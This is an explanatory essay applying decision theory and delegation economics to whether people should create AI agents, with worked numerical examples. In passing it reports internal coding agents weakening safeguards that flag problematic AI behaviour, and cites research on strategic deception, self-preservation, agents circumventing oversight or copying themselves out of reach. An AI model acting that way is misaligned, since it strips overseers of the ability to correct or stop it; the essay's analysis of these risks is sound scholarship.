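# Creating AI Agents: Weighing a Certain Small Loss of Control Against Uncertain Large Benefits

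## The choice and its parts

An AI agent is software that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, with little step-by-step direction from the people it works for. Companies use agents to write code, search the web, make purchases and operate other software. An agent's principal is whoever decides to create it or to give it a job that people used to do. The principal is certain to lose some control over how the job gets done, in return for benefits that may be large but may never arrive. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has several rules for making such a choice, and they can lead to different decisions.

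A training run for a large AI model can last for weeks, and somebody has to watch it, notice faults, and restart it or change its settings. A laboratory can leave that work to its researchers, or it can deploy an agent with access to the logs and permission to act on them. OpenAI has made many such choices and estimated the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running and serving models. The company's researchers still valued the agents highly. When surveyed about a hypothetical trade, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. Because the trade was hypothetical, the answer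 is better evidence of how much researchers like the agents than of how much the agents accomplish.

OpenAI faces the same choice on a far larger scale. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses agents internally, sets a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper, help solve the problem of aligning AI systems with human purposes, and strengthen defences against dangerous agents. It also concedes that safety work may not keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. There are success rates from past cases for watching a training run, but none for an automated researcher.

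At any scale, the principal can decline to create the agent and go on as before, or create it and accept the loss of control for a benefit that may not come. Trials, delays and narrow permissions are intermediate options, but each still requires the principal to decide how much control to hand over and when.

### Who decides

The laboratory is the familiar decision-maker. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August 2026, agents there were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour.

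An AI system that creates other agents is in the same position. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, list its options when it has a task. It can do the task itself, or pass it to a subagent (an agent that another agent creates or directs to do part of its work) whose abilities it knows fully, an agent it has come to trust, or one it has never worked with. These options differ in expected cost and in how confident the system can be in the result. An AI system might also create a successor, an agent that replaces or outgrows it. The simpler cases are already routine. OpenAI's figures for agents running at the same time include subagents launched, directly or indirectly, by the agents a researcher started.

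In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) count among an agent's capacities the ability to assign expected values to its possible actions and to choose by those values or by some other criterion. It therefore makes sense to ask which decision rule an AI system should follow, as it does for a laboratory. But while a laboratory hands over its own authority, an AI system usually hands over authority that somebody lent it, so the control that is lost may be that person's.

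### Three meanings of loss of control

"Loss of control" covers too many things to be weighed as one item. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the definitions in the AI literature and found no consensus that a decision-maker could use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves the phrase for AI systems that come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", whether people ceded that control passively or the systems undermined it. That definition is too narrow for someone deciding whether an agent may restart a job. It is more useful here to define loss of control as any reduction, however small, in the principal's power to foresee, correct or stop what the agent does. People use the term for the handover of authority, which is certain, and for two uncertain outcomes, a weaker ability to correct or withdraw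 the agent later and harm from an agent that acts against the principal.

The principal loses some control as soon as the agent starts work. Delegation means letting an agent make decisions that the principal would otherwise make, and Tomašev and colleagues stress that authority and responsibility pass along with the task. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes everyday cases in which one agent reads diagnostic logs and then changes a job's configuration, and another restarts a service on a high-performance computing system. The principal cannot keep this authority and still get the benefit. Chai and Railton give the example of driverless taxis, which would be of little use if passengers had to specify every action, and which must sometimes avoid an accident before anyone could consult a human. The principal therefore loses this control whether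 the outcome is good or bad, and in that sense the loss is certain.

The principal can decide how much control to give up. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring a person's approval for some actions and making agents "time out" until somebody reviews and reauthorises them. They also say that some decisions, such as large irreversible financial transactions, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. Each such limit restores some control but makes the agent less useful.

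*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, the handover need not be a loss, since a laboratory whose agents keep its training runs going may well achieve more of its goals than before. That is a fair point, but the extra goals achieved are the benefit, and counting them again as control regained would make every useful agent appear to involve no loss of control. It is easier to accept the paper's other observation, that control exists at different levels and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. For example, a laboratory that lets an agent restart a run can still cancel the run.

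People can delegate a good deal to an agent and still keep that remaining power to correct or withdraw it. Experienced users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, tend to stop approving each action but interrupt the agent more often, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. But *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which examined incidents in which agents failed their users, found interfaces that let people hand over authority but gave them almost no way to limit it. Users who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, through an administrator, a second device or police entering an apartment. They could undo an action only where the designers had preserved what the reversal required, which means that much of a user's control is decided before the agent starts acting.

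Switching off an agent partway through a task can leave the task half done. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that stops after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting. Switching off an agent should also stop any subagents it has started. A principal can lose the ability to stop an agent, either because the agent has copied its code to machines out of reach, or because so much depends on the agent that stopping it would be too disruptive, as with the electric grid. This dependence can grow without any misbehaviour. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish passive loss of control, in which the decisions people have delegated become too complex or opaque for them to oversee, from active loss of control, in which the AI system circumvents or opposes oversight. A principal that hands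 real work to an agent will probably lose some power to correct it, but cannot know how much when it makes the choice.

Harm from an agent that acts against its principal is possible but not certain. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates a task to another whose motives differ from its own. In an AI system this difference, called misalignment, can arise because the designers specified the objective badly or because the system exploits loopholes. Uuk and colleagues note that sufficient safety measures might still contain a misaligned system. They also assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". Much of that evidence came from artificial settings, and the systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier.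 In October 2026, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents, during ordinary work, had weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour, which damaged the company's means of correction, whatever the agents were pursuing.

An example from Shavit and colleagues shows all of these parts. A user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user gave the assistant authority to spend money by making the request, and lost the power to correct the purchase when the refund period ended, before noticing the mistake. The harm is the wasted money. With a better assistant, the user would have handed over the same authority and received the supplies for the cake.

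### The choice in numbers

A numerical example keeps these parts separate. In version A, creating the agent brings a certain loss of 1, which represents the authority the principal hands over, and a 5% chance of a benefit of 100. Version B adds a separate chance, q, of a loss of 1,000. Refusing is worth 0 in both versions, assuming that refusing changes nothing else. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real system.

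| What happens | Chance in version A | Chance in version B | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal refuses | does not apply | does not apply | 0 |
| The benefit arrives | 5% | 5% | 100 − 1 = 99 |
| Neither benefit nor large loss | 95% | 95% − q | −1 |
| The agent causes the large loss | 0 | q | −1,000 − 1 = −1,001 |

The outcomes in version B are mutually exclusive, which keeps the arithmetic simple. If the same agent could bring both the benefit and the loss, there would be another possible payoff, −901.

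The table has no row for the weaker ability to correct the agent, because that ability affects the size of the other entries. If the principal can still stop the agent in time, q is smaller or the loss is well below 1,000.

### Probability, utility and risk

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, that expresses how likely an outcome is. It can be based on a record of similar cases, as OpenAI's 79% is. Without such a record, it can express a person's degree of belief, as a figure for q usually would.

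Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the decision-maker. It need not be proportional to money or any other quantity. For example, a second million dollars usually matters less than the first. The payoffs in the table are amounts of value to the principal, but a payoff of 99 does not necessarily matter 99 times as much as a payoff of 1.

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A coin toss that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is the average payout over a long series of tosses, though no single toss pays 5.

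Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. A risk-averse person would take a sure 5 over the coin toss, and might even take a sure 4. This need not be an arithmetic mistake, because a person who gets only one toss won't receive the average payoff.

Ambiguity means not knowing the probabilities themselves. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is known, so only the result is uncertain, whereas the value of q is uncertain too. Uuk and colleagues say that "weakly plausible" describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate, so their verdict can't be used to derive a value for q.

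A principal that counts possible harm as part of the small, certain loss from creating an agent obscures the risk it is taking. Suppose that handing over control loses 1, the possible benefit is 100, and there is a probability q of harm that would lose another 1,000. If q is one in a thousand, the expected loss from harm is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the principal records a certain loss of 2. The actual outcomes are a loss of 1, a loss of 1,001, or a gain of 99. The single figure doesn't show the small chance of a very large loss, which a risk-averse principal would want to know about. It also depends on the estimate of q. If the real chance of harm is one in a hundred, the recorded loss should have been 11.

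## Expected value and the worth of control

A principal that follows expected value creates the agent whenever the agent's expected value is above 0, the value of refusing. In version A, the agent brings a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 and a certain loss of 1, so its expected value is 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4. The principal therefore creates the agent, despite a 95% chance of losing 1 and gaining nothing. If the chance of the benefit is p, the expected value is 100p − 1, which is above 0 when p is above 1%.

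In version B the principal also subtracts the expected harm, 1,000 × q, which leaves 4 − 1,000q. The last column of the table shows how likely the benefit must be for the principal to break even at each value of q.

| Chance of the large loss, q | Expected value of creating the agent | Chance of benefit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (version A) | +4 | 1% |
| 0.1% | +3 | 2% |
| 0.4% | 0 | 5% |
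| 1% | −6 | 11% |

The large loss is ten times the size of the benefit, so an extra 0.1 percentage points on q cancels a full percentage point on the chance of the benefit. The answer therefore depends on whether q is nearer one in a thousand or one in a hundred, and few principals could tell which. A principal would need a record of about 750 similar, independent cases without a single large loss to be 95% confident that q is below 0.4%. A new kind of agent has no such record, which is why some decision rules don't require trusted probabilities. Expected value also ranks version A's benefit no higher than a one-in-a-million chance of 5 million, which troubles many people who otherwise accept the rule.

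The usual argument for maximising expected value relies on repetition. A laboratory that makes a thousand separate choices like version A can expect to gain about 4,000 in total, and is nearly certain to end up well ahead even though most of the agents bring no benefit. This argument suits small delegations, such as letting agents restart jobs, but is poorly suited to an automated researcher, which a laboratory may create only once. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, gave a justification that does not need repetition. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. But this supports the calculations above only if utility is proportional to the payoffs.

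The same arithmetic can be used to value the control that the principal keeps. Suppose that q is 1% when nobody can stop the agent, so the expected harm is 10. A means of stopping the agent that works in 60% of the harmful cases then brings the expected value of version B back to zero. If the safeguards also halved the expected benefit from 5 to 2.5, they would have to work in 85% of the harmful cases. In this example, handing over authority lowers the expected value by 1, while the power to correct the agent afterwards can raise it by up to 10. A principal with limited resources for control should therefore put most of them into being able to stop the agent.

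### Delegating to a biased agent

The example takes the probabilities as given. Economists who study delegation instead begin with an agent that knows something the principal does not and wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström set out this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, and a simple version of his model shows how much misalignment an agent's knowledge can offset.

Suppose an agent can tell from a job's logs how much computing time the job needs. The principal cannot, and regards any amount from 0 to 1,000 hours as equally likely. Let θ be the time the job needs and b the extra time the agent always wants it to get, both in thousands of hours. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the time the job gets and θ, so one large error is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

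If the principal sets the time itself, its best choice is the middle, 0.5. Its average loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, for a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. If it delegates, the agent chooses θ + b, so the error is always b and the loss is b². The principal should therefore delegate when b² is below 1/12, or when b is below about 0.29. This threshold allows a lot of misalignment, since an agent with a bias of 0.25 wastes 250 hours on every job and the principal still does better on average than by setting the time itself.

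A principal that knows more should accept less bias in its agent. If it knew that the job needed between 400 and 600 hours, the variance would fall to about 0.0033, and it should delegate only to an agent with a bias of less than about 58 hours. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole reached a related conclusion in a 1997 model of authority in organisations, in which delegation becomes attractive when the agent is well informed and shares the principal's aims.

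A cautious principal might prefer to ask for the agent's advice but make the decision itself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent that wants more computing time has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal that knows this discounts what it hears, so only coarse messages remain believable. With b = 0.1, the agent can credibly convey at most whether the job needs more or less than 300 hours. The principal then allots 650 hours or 150, and its average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.01 if it had delegated.

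Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto typically lowers the principal's expected utility, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent that expects a veto has a reason to shape its proposals to get past it. This finding may not extend to the approval steps that Shavit and colleagues recommend for AI agents. Those steps are meant for costly, irreversible actions, while Dessein's model assumes only a modest, predictable bias and a loss that grows smoothly with the error.

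When a decision has only two options, asking for advice and delegating can lead to the same outcome. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that this is true of accepting or rejecting a project when the principal has no information of its own. An engineer who approves an agent's request to restart a job without being able to check the reasons for it has in effect delegated the decision.

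Holmström let the agent choose freely within limits. If the agent always wants b too much, the best limit is a cap at 1 − b. For an agent with a bias of 0.2, a cap of 800 hours reduces the average loss from 0.04 to about 0.029, because it holds the agent back on the largest jobs. With the best cap, delegation beats guessing for any bias below 0.5.

All of this assumes that the principal knows b. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that this is unrealistic for AI systems. If b is uncertain, the expected loss from delegating is the average of b², and a small chance of a large bias can account for most of it. Suppose that the agent's bias is 0.1 with a probability of 90% and 1 with a probability of 10%. The average bias is 0.19, well below 0.29, but the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, and the principal does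 better by guessing. A principal that can't measure an agent's misalignment may still be able to limit the resulting loss. With a cap of 900 hours, the badly biased agent would wastefully give every job 900 hours, but the expected loss would fall to about 0.032, and delegating is again the better choice.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann and colleagues build a more general model, in which the principal may be unsure of an agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), alignment (how closely its aims match the principal's) and reach (the range of actions and problems open to it). They use it to separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether to trust an agent with every decision, and whether to trust it with decisions of one kind.

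Consider an agent that has the same aims as the principal and faces the same problems, but has different beliefs. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that the principal should be willing to hand over any decision to such an agent if and only if the principal totally trusts it. Total trust means that whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the principal also expects it to be at least t. An agent can be better informed than the principal and still not meet this condition. Suppose that when an agent puts the chance of a successful restart at 90%, restarts succeed 60% of the time. Delegation works well if a restart is worth trying at even odds, but badly if it is worth trying only when success is at least 80% likely, because the agent will go ahead in cases where the principal, knowing the agent's record, would hold back.

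If the agent's aims may differ too, the requirement becomes stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal willing to delegate every decision must agree with the agent's preferences between any two actions after learning what the agent believes and wants. If the principal would prefer to pause a job in some situation and the agent would prefer to continue it, one can construct a decision in which the two options differ only in that situation. Delegating that decision can only hurt the principal, so a single disagreement rules out delegating everything.

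The proof needs a condition called richness, which lets one splice any two actions together to make a third. Without it, the trap might not be a decision the agent could face. An agent that only restarts jobs will never meet most of the decisions the proof relies on, and its disagreements with the principal about other matters have no effect. Much of the practical dispute over how aligned an agent must be is about how rich its set of possible actions is. The theorem matters much more for an automated researcher than for an agent that watches a training run.

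Even within one kind of decision, some disagreement can be harmless. In the paper's example, a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely may be offered a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, but doesn't yet know the price. The agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal thinks the agent is so underconfident that an estimate of 60% means it will certainly rain and 40% means it certainly won't. Whatever the price, the principal does at least as well by letting the agent decide. Yet if the price is 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 60%, the agent will refuse the ticket, while the principal, on hearing that estimate, would want to buy it.

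Another example weighs Bob's better information against his misalignment with Alice. Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get 0. On her own, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can first look into a different box, which lets him rule out one of the two values that Alice's box does not hold. If he shared her aims, he would leave her box shut after ruling out 8, since the remaining values average −1, and she would get 2.33 on average. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, with equal chance, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for her. Averaging Alice's payoffs over the paper's list of twelve cases gives 1.92, slightly less than she gets on her own.

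Alice therefore gains 0.33 from Bob's information and loses 0.42 from his misalignment, so she should keep the decision, though only just. The paper's printed scores of −0.92 with delegation and −2.0 without, where lower is better, greatly exaggerate the gap. Alice would have lost nothing from a smaller misalignment, because Bob would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned Bob if his payoff differed from hers by anything between −1.5 and 1. A third example, in which a risk-averse agent is supposed to be worth its fee, fails because the listed outcomes average about −2.1 with delegation and 0 without. The theorems do not depend on these examples.

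An agent's wider options can justify delegating to it, even if it is no more accurate than the principal. Alice and Bob now have the same beliefs and aims, and both open a box only if its average payoff is at least 0. Bob can reach two boxes that Alice cannot.

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average if opened | Average under the rule | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | 2 | Alice and Bob |
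| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | 0 | Alice and Bob |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | 0 (left shut) | Alice and Bob |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | Bob only |

If each box within reach is equally likely to come up, Alice averages (2 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 on her own and (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5) / 5 = 1.9 through Bob. She gains 1.23 per decision, and would still gain if Bob were mildly misaligned and kept a fee of 1 each time. Herrmann and colleagues add that Alice could benefit even from an agent that was trying to harm her, provided that its worst option was better for her than her own best option.

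The same reasoning can count against an agent. Their paper mentions high-stakes automated negotiations that a person acting alone might never have entered, and manipulation techniques that people lack. Suppose Bob's wider access also exposes Alice to a sixth box, as likely as the others, which he cannot refuse to open. If it loses more than 5.5 on average, Alice is better off without him, even though he is perfectly aligned and makes no mistakes. In version B, greater reach is likely to raise both q and the chance of the benefit, so a principal who counts the new opportunities also has to consider the new dangers that come with them.

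A principal who delegates one kind of decision also needs to know which kinds the agent handles well. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives the example of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance is on long spans, so the span a person is on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. Someone who trusts only spans shorter than 6 metres should therefore not cross if they can't see the supports, even though the 5-metre average is below their limit. If they can see the supports, they can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Gans shows that users who can tell where an AI system is reliable gain from it even when adopting it without that knowledge would be a mistake, though learning where it is reliable can take a long time.

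OpenAI's success rates show how much this can matter. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure is worth −1.5. At a success rate of 79%, an agent that monitors training runs is worth 0.79 − 0.21 × 1.5 = 0.475 per task. At 25%, an agent that writes code for serving models is worth 0.25 − 0.75 × 1.5 = −0.875 per task. A laboratory that delegated equal numbers of both tasks would lose 0.2 per task on average and might conclude that agents were not worth having.

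### Whether control is worth having for itself

So far we have valued control only for its results, so the certain loss of 1 needs some explanation. Part of the loss may be practical, since staff who stop doing a job lose touch with it and must spend time following what the agent does. People may also value being in charge for its own sake, and economists have measured how much they will pay for it.

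A 2012 draft of *The Control Premium* describes one such experiment. Its 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, took a quiz of logic and reasoning questions, and each was matched with an anonymous partner who took a different quiz. In the main versions of the experiment, they first previewed the questions and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer each one correctly. They then chose repeatedly between an asset that paid $20 if they answered a given question correctly and one that paid $20 if their partner answered a different question correctly. Because the prize was the same, anyone interested only in money should have bet on whoever they had rated more likely to succeed.

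The published version of *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) reports that participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of decisions, when following their own estimates of the chances of winning would have led them to do so in 56.4%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. Overconfidence can't account for this, because the participants' estimates already included whatever overconfidence they had. In the draft, the most common premium for control was zero, more than a quarter of participants paid a positive one, and a few paid to avoid control. Telling participants more about their partners did not clearly shrink the average premium, so dislike of an unknown partner is probably not the main reason for it.

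*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people value control for its own sake. Subjects first stated how much effort an agent would have to make before they would hand over a decision. Each answer implied that the subject saw two gambles over money as equally good, one from keeping the decision and one from delegating it. Later the subjects valued the same gambles with no decision attached. If control had no value of its own, the two gambles should have been worth the same. A large majority valued the gamble from delegating more, so they had demanded extra money to give up the decision.

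Later experiments help explain why people pay to keep control. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested whether subjects in France and Japan valued control out of a desire for power, independence from others or self-reliance. Only self-reliance made a significant difference in either country. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) again found that people paid to keep control when someone else's choice would otherwise certainly be imposed on them, but concluded that letting a random draw decide whose choice counts need not feel like a loss of autonomy.

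There is a reasonable case for letting a laboratory count such a preference. Decision theory does not restrict what people may care about, and someone who would rather earn less and decide for themselves is not making a mistake. The preference may matter more when the control belongs to the public. Many people would think something had been lost if AI agents made most of a society's important decisions, even if the decisions were good. A reluctance to delegate can also protect a principal who underestimates q.

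The case against is that a laboratory's decisions affect many people outside it. If an automated researcher would help to find a treatment for a disease, the satisfaction that staff take in doing the research themselves is a poor reason to make patients wait. The finding about self-reliance strengthens this objection, because self-reliance benefits the person who does the work, and an organisation's managers gave up most of that benefit when they hired researchers. It is also not obvious that the researchers feel the loss. The OpenAI researchers who said in a survey that they would give up computing power to keep their agents are unlikely to have a strong wish to do without them.

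It is also a bad idea to use the preference for control as protection against an estimate of q that may be too low. A principal that distrusts its estimate should raise it or adopt a rule that accounts for the doubt, because a fixed deduction for lost control is the same whether the agent is dangerous or harmless. The preference can legitimately be part of the certain loss if the principal counts it only once and can say whose control is being lost, but it will seldom change the decision. If a principal in version B deducted a further 15% of the expected benefit of 5 for giving up control, the deduction would be 0.75, and the highest acceptable q would fall from 0.4% to 0.325%. In version A, the certain loss would have to rise from 1 to 5 before refusing became as good as creating the agent.

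### Blame and credit

People deciding whether to use an AI system may also hold on to control because of what will happen to them if the system makes a mistake. Lehner and Yeo (2025) include this in a calculation of expected value in *When is using AI the rational choice?*. Their main example, which uses invented numbers, is a clinic deciding whether its radiologists should use AI to look for cancer. With the AI, clinicians find 80% of cancers instead of 72.5% and raise fewer false alarms. Judged by outcomes alone, the average value of a case rises from 0.18 to 0.40.

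That improvement is the net result of gains and losses in different patients. In 2.5% of cases, the clinician finds a cancer that she would have missed on her own. In 1%, the AI misleads her into missing one that she would have found. Clinics routinely review missed cancers, so Lehner and Yeo assume that 80% of these misses are discovered, each bringing a loss of 30 from blame and legal trouble. Nobody has much reason to investigate a correct diagnosis, so they assume that only 1% of the extra detections are recognized as such, each bringing a gain of 5 in credit.

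The expected blame is 0.01 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.24 per case, and the expected credit is 0.025 × 0.01 × 5, or about 0.001. After smaller terms for false alarms are included, using the AI is worth 0.15 to the decision-maker, less than the 0.18 from not using it. On these numbers, the decision-maker should refuse a system that more than doubles the value of the outcomes. But the result is fragile, because if the blame for each discovered miss were 26 instead of 30, the decision-maker would do slightly better by using the AI.

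Lehner and Yeo's real-world example is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. In September 2023, a report found that its taxis in San Francisco caused 94% fewer accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere and later gave up the business. Lehner and Yeo attribute these decisions to a single accident of a kind that a human driver would not have caused. No one could speak up for the company on behalf of the people whom safer taxis would have spared, because those people could not be identified.

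A principal can reduce the imbalance by changing how people use the system. In Lehner and Yeo's simulations, it almost disappears if the clinic accepts the AI's confident findings of cancer and has clinicians read the remaining scans without its help, because the AI's output then can't lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis. The principal can also run a new system alongside the old one. The paper considers software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend if released on parole. If a new program replaces the old one, the public hears about crimes by people whom only the new program would have released, but showing parole boards the recommendations of both programs reveals the old program's mistakes too.

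An AI company may have the opposite imbalance. It collects much of the revenue when an agent succeeds, while a large enough accident would mostly harm people outside the company. Suppose the laboratory in version B receives the whole benefit but bears only a tenth of the large loss. When q is 1%, creating the agent is then worth 5 − 1 − 1 = +3 to the laboratory but −6 to everyone combined.

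## Very large benefits at very small probabilities

In version A, the size and probability of the benefit are known. For an agent such as an automated researcher, the probability is a guess, and nobody can say how large the benefit might be. A principal that maximises expected value can then offset any fall in the probability by imagining a larger benefit. If the probability in version A falls a thousandfold and the benefit grows a thousandfold, creating the agent is still worth 4.

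| Chance of the benefit | Size of the benefit | Expected value after the certain loss of 1 | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | +4 | almost 100% |
| 0.005% | 100,000 | +4 | 4.9% |
| 0.000005% | 100 million | +4 | 0.005% |

The argument from repetition supports creating the agents in the first row but not those in the other two. A laboratory that created a thousand agents like those in the second row would have a 95% chance of losing 1,000 and gaining nothing.

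*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on value must accept this, because a chance ε of any V above v/ε has a higher expected value than v. A principal who reasons this way would give up control worth 1 unit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any benefit worth more than a trillion units.

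Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines someone exploiting this. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the wallet's value. A lower probability would not have protected him, because the mugger could have added more zeros to the promise. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and relies not on magic but on the minute chance that an everyday action affects humanity's long-term future. Someone who wanted a laboratory to build an agent could likewise describe a larger benefit each time the laboratory doubted the last one.

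### The argument without expected value

Giving up expected value is not enough to avoid fanaticism. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent. The person accepts 50,000 of them and dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10^21 of giving 10^50,000 years.

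The argument has two premises:

1. *Trade-offs.* There is some fixed fraction below 1, such as 0.999, by which one can always cut the chance of a prize and make up for the cut with a larger prize.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Because the fraction is fixed, repeated cuts bring the chance below any positive number. If each swap multiplies the chance by 0.999, going from certainty to one in a million takes about 13,800 swaps. By transitivity, the last ticket is better than the first. Neither premise includes a rule for combining probabilities with values, so people who dislike risk can accept both. Risk-weighted expected utility, which can give extra weight to bad outcomes, raises the prize required but does not otherwise change the result.

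Some philosophers reject transitivity, usually because of cases in which options differ in several kinds of value. Those cases give little reason to reject it here, because the devil's tickets differ only in the number of years and the chance of getting them. Someone who preferred each ticket to the one before, but the first to the last, might also pay for every swap from the first ticket to the last and back to the first, and end up with the ticket they started with. Most of the dispute is therefore about trade-offs.

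### A ceiling on value

One reason to reject the trade-offs premise is that utility may have an upper limit. Suppose no benefit can be worth more than 10,000 to the principal. Then a chance below one in 10,000 can never make up for a certain loss of 1, so the principal should refuse the agents in the second and third rows of the table. The value of a company's profits to its owners plausibly has such a limit, since there is only so much they can do with money.

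A ceiling on the value of saving lives is harder to believe in, because a life is not worth less when someone else has already saved many others. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, with a ceiling on the total value in the universe, the good people can do here might be trivial if distant galaxies already contained enough happy lives. A ceiling can also produce extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life come very close to the limit. One coin toss offers 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone with this ceiling could choose the first to avoid the extra second of misery.

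A defender can reply that no laboratory will face such prizes, and that a high enough ceiling would not affect ordinary decisions. But with a higher ceiling, more very unlikely benefits can justify giving up control. If the ceiling is a billion, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion is worth up to 1,000, far more than the control the principal gives up.

A principal that is unsure whether there is a ceiling can still end up accepting tiny chances of very large benefits. Suppose it gives 99% of the weight to a theory with a ceiling of 10,000 and 1% to a theory with none, then adds the weighted values. It will accept a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit if the benefit is large enough, about 100 million instead of the 1 million it would require if it were certain there was no ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas show that this happens whenever a person uses expected utility to treat doubts about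 value in the same way as doubts about facts, and gives any weight to a theory without a ceiling. The principal could avoid this by following only the theory it thinks most likely.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes a different solution, treating very small probabilities as zero however large the utilities attached to them. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". He also argues that people live only once, and so can't repeat a gamble often enough to benefit from it. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and that if all of them maximise expected value, even very unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. This reply is good for a chance of one in a thousand but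 weak for one in 10^21. It also requires the gambles to be independent, because a thousand laboratories that bet on the same mistaken assumption will all lose.

It is difficult to say which possibilities a principal should ignore. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous number. The game is obviously worth playing, but each result is so unlikely that a person who ignored small probabilities would ignore them all. That person could also end up ignoring any benefit that is described in enough detail. For example, a disease may have a 5% chance of being cured but almost no chance of being cured by a particular method on a particular day. Petra Kosonen calls the simple rule of ignoring small probabilities Naive Discounting. According to a forum *Summary* of her working paper on the value of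 the far future, she objects that it is unclear what follows from the rule.

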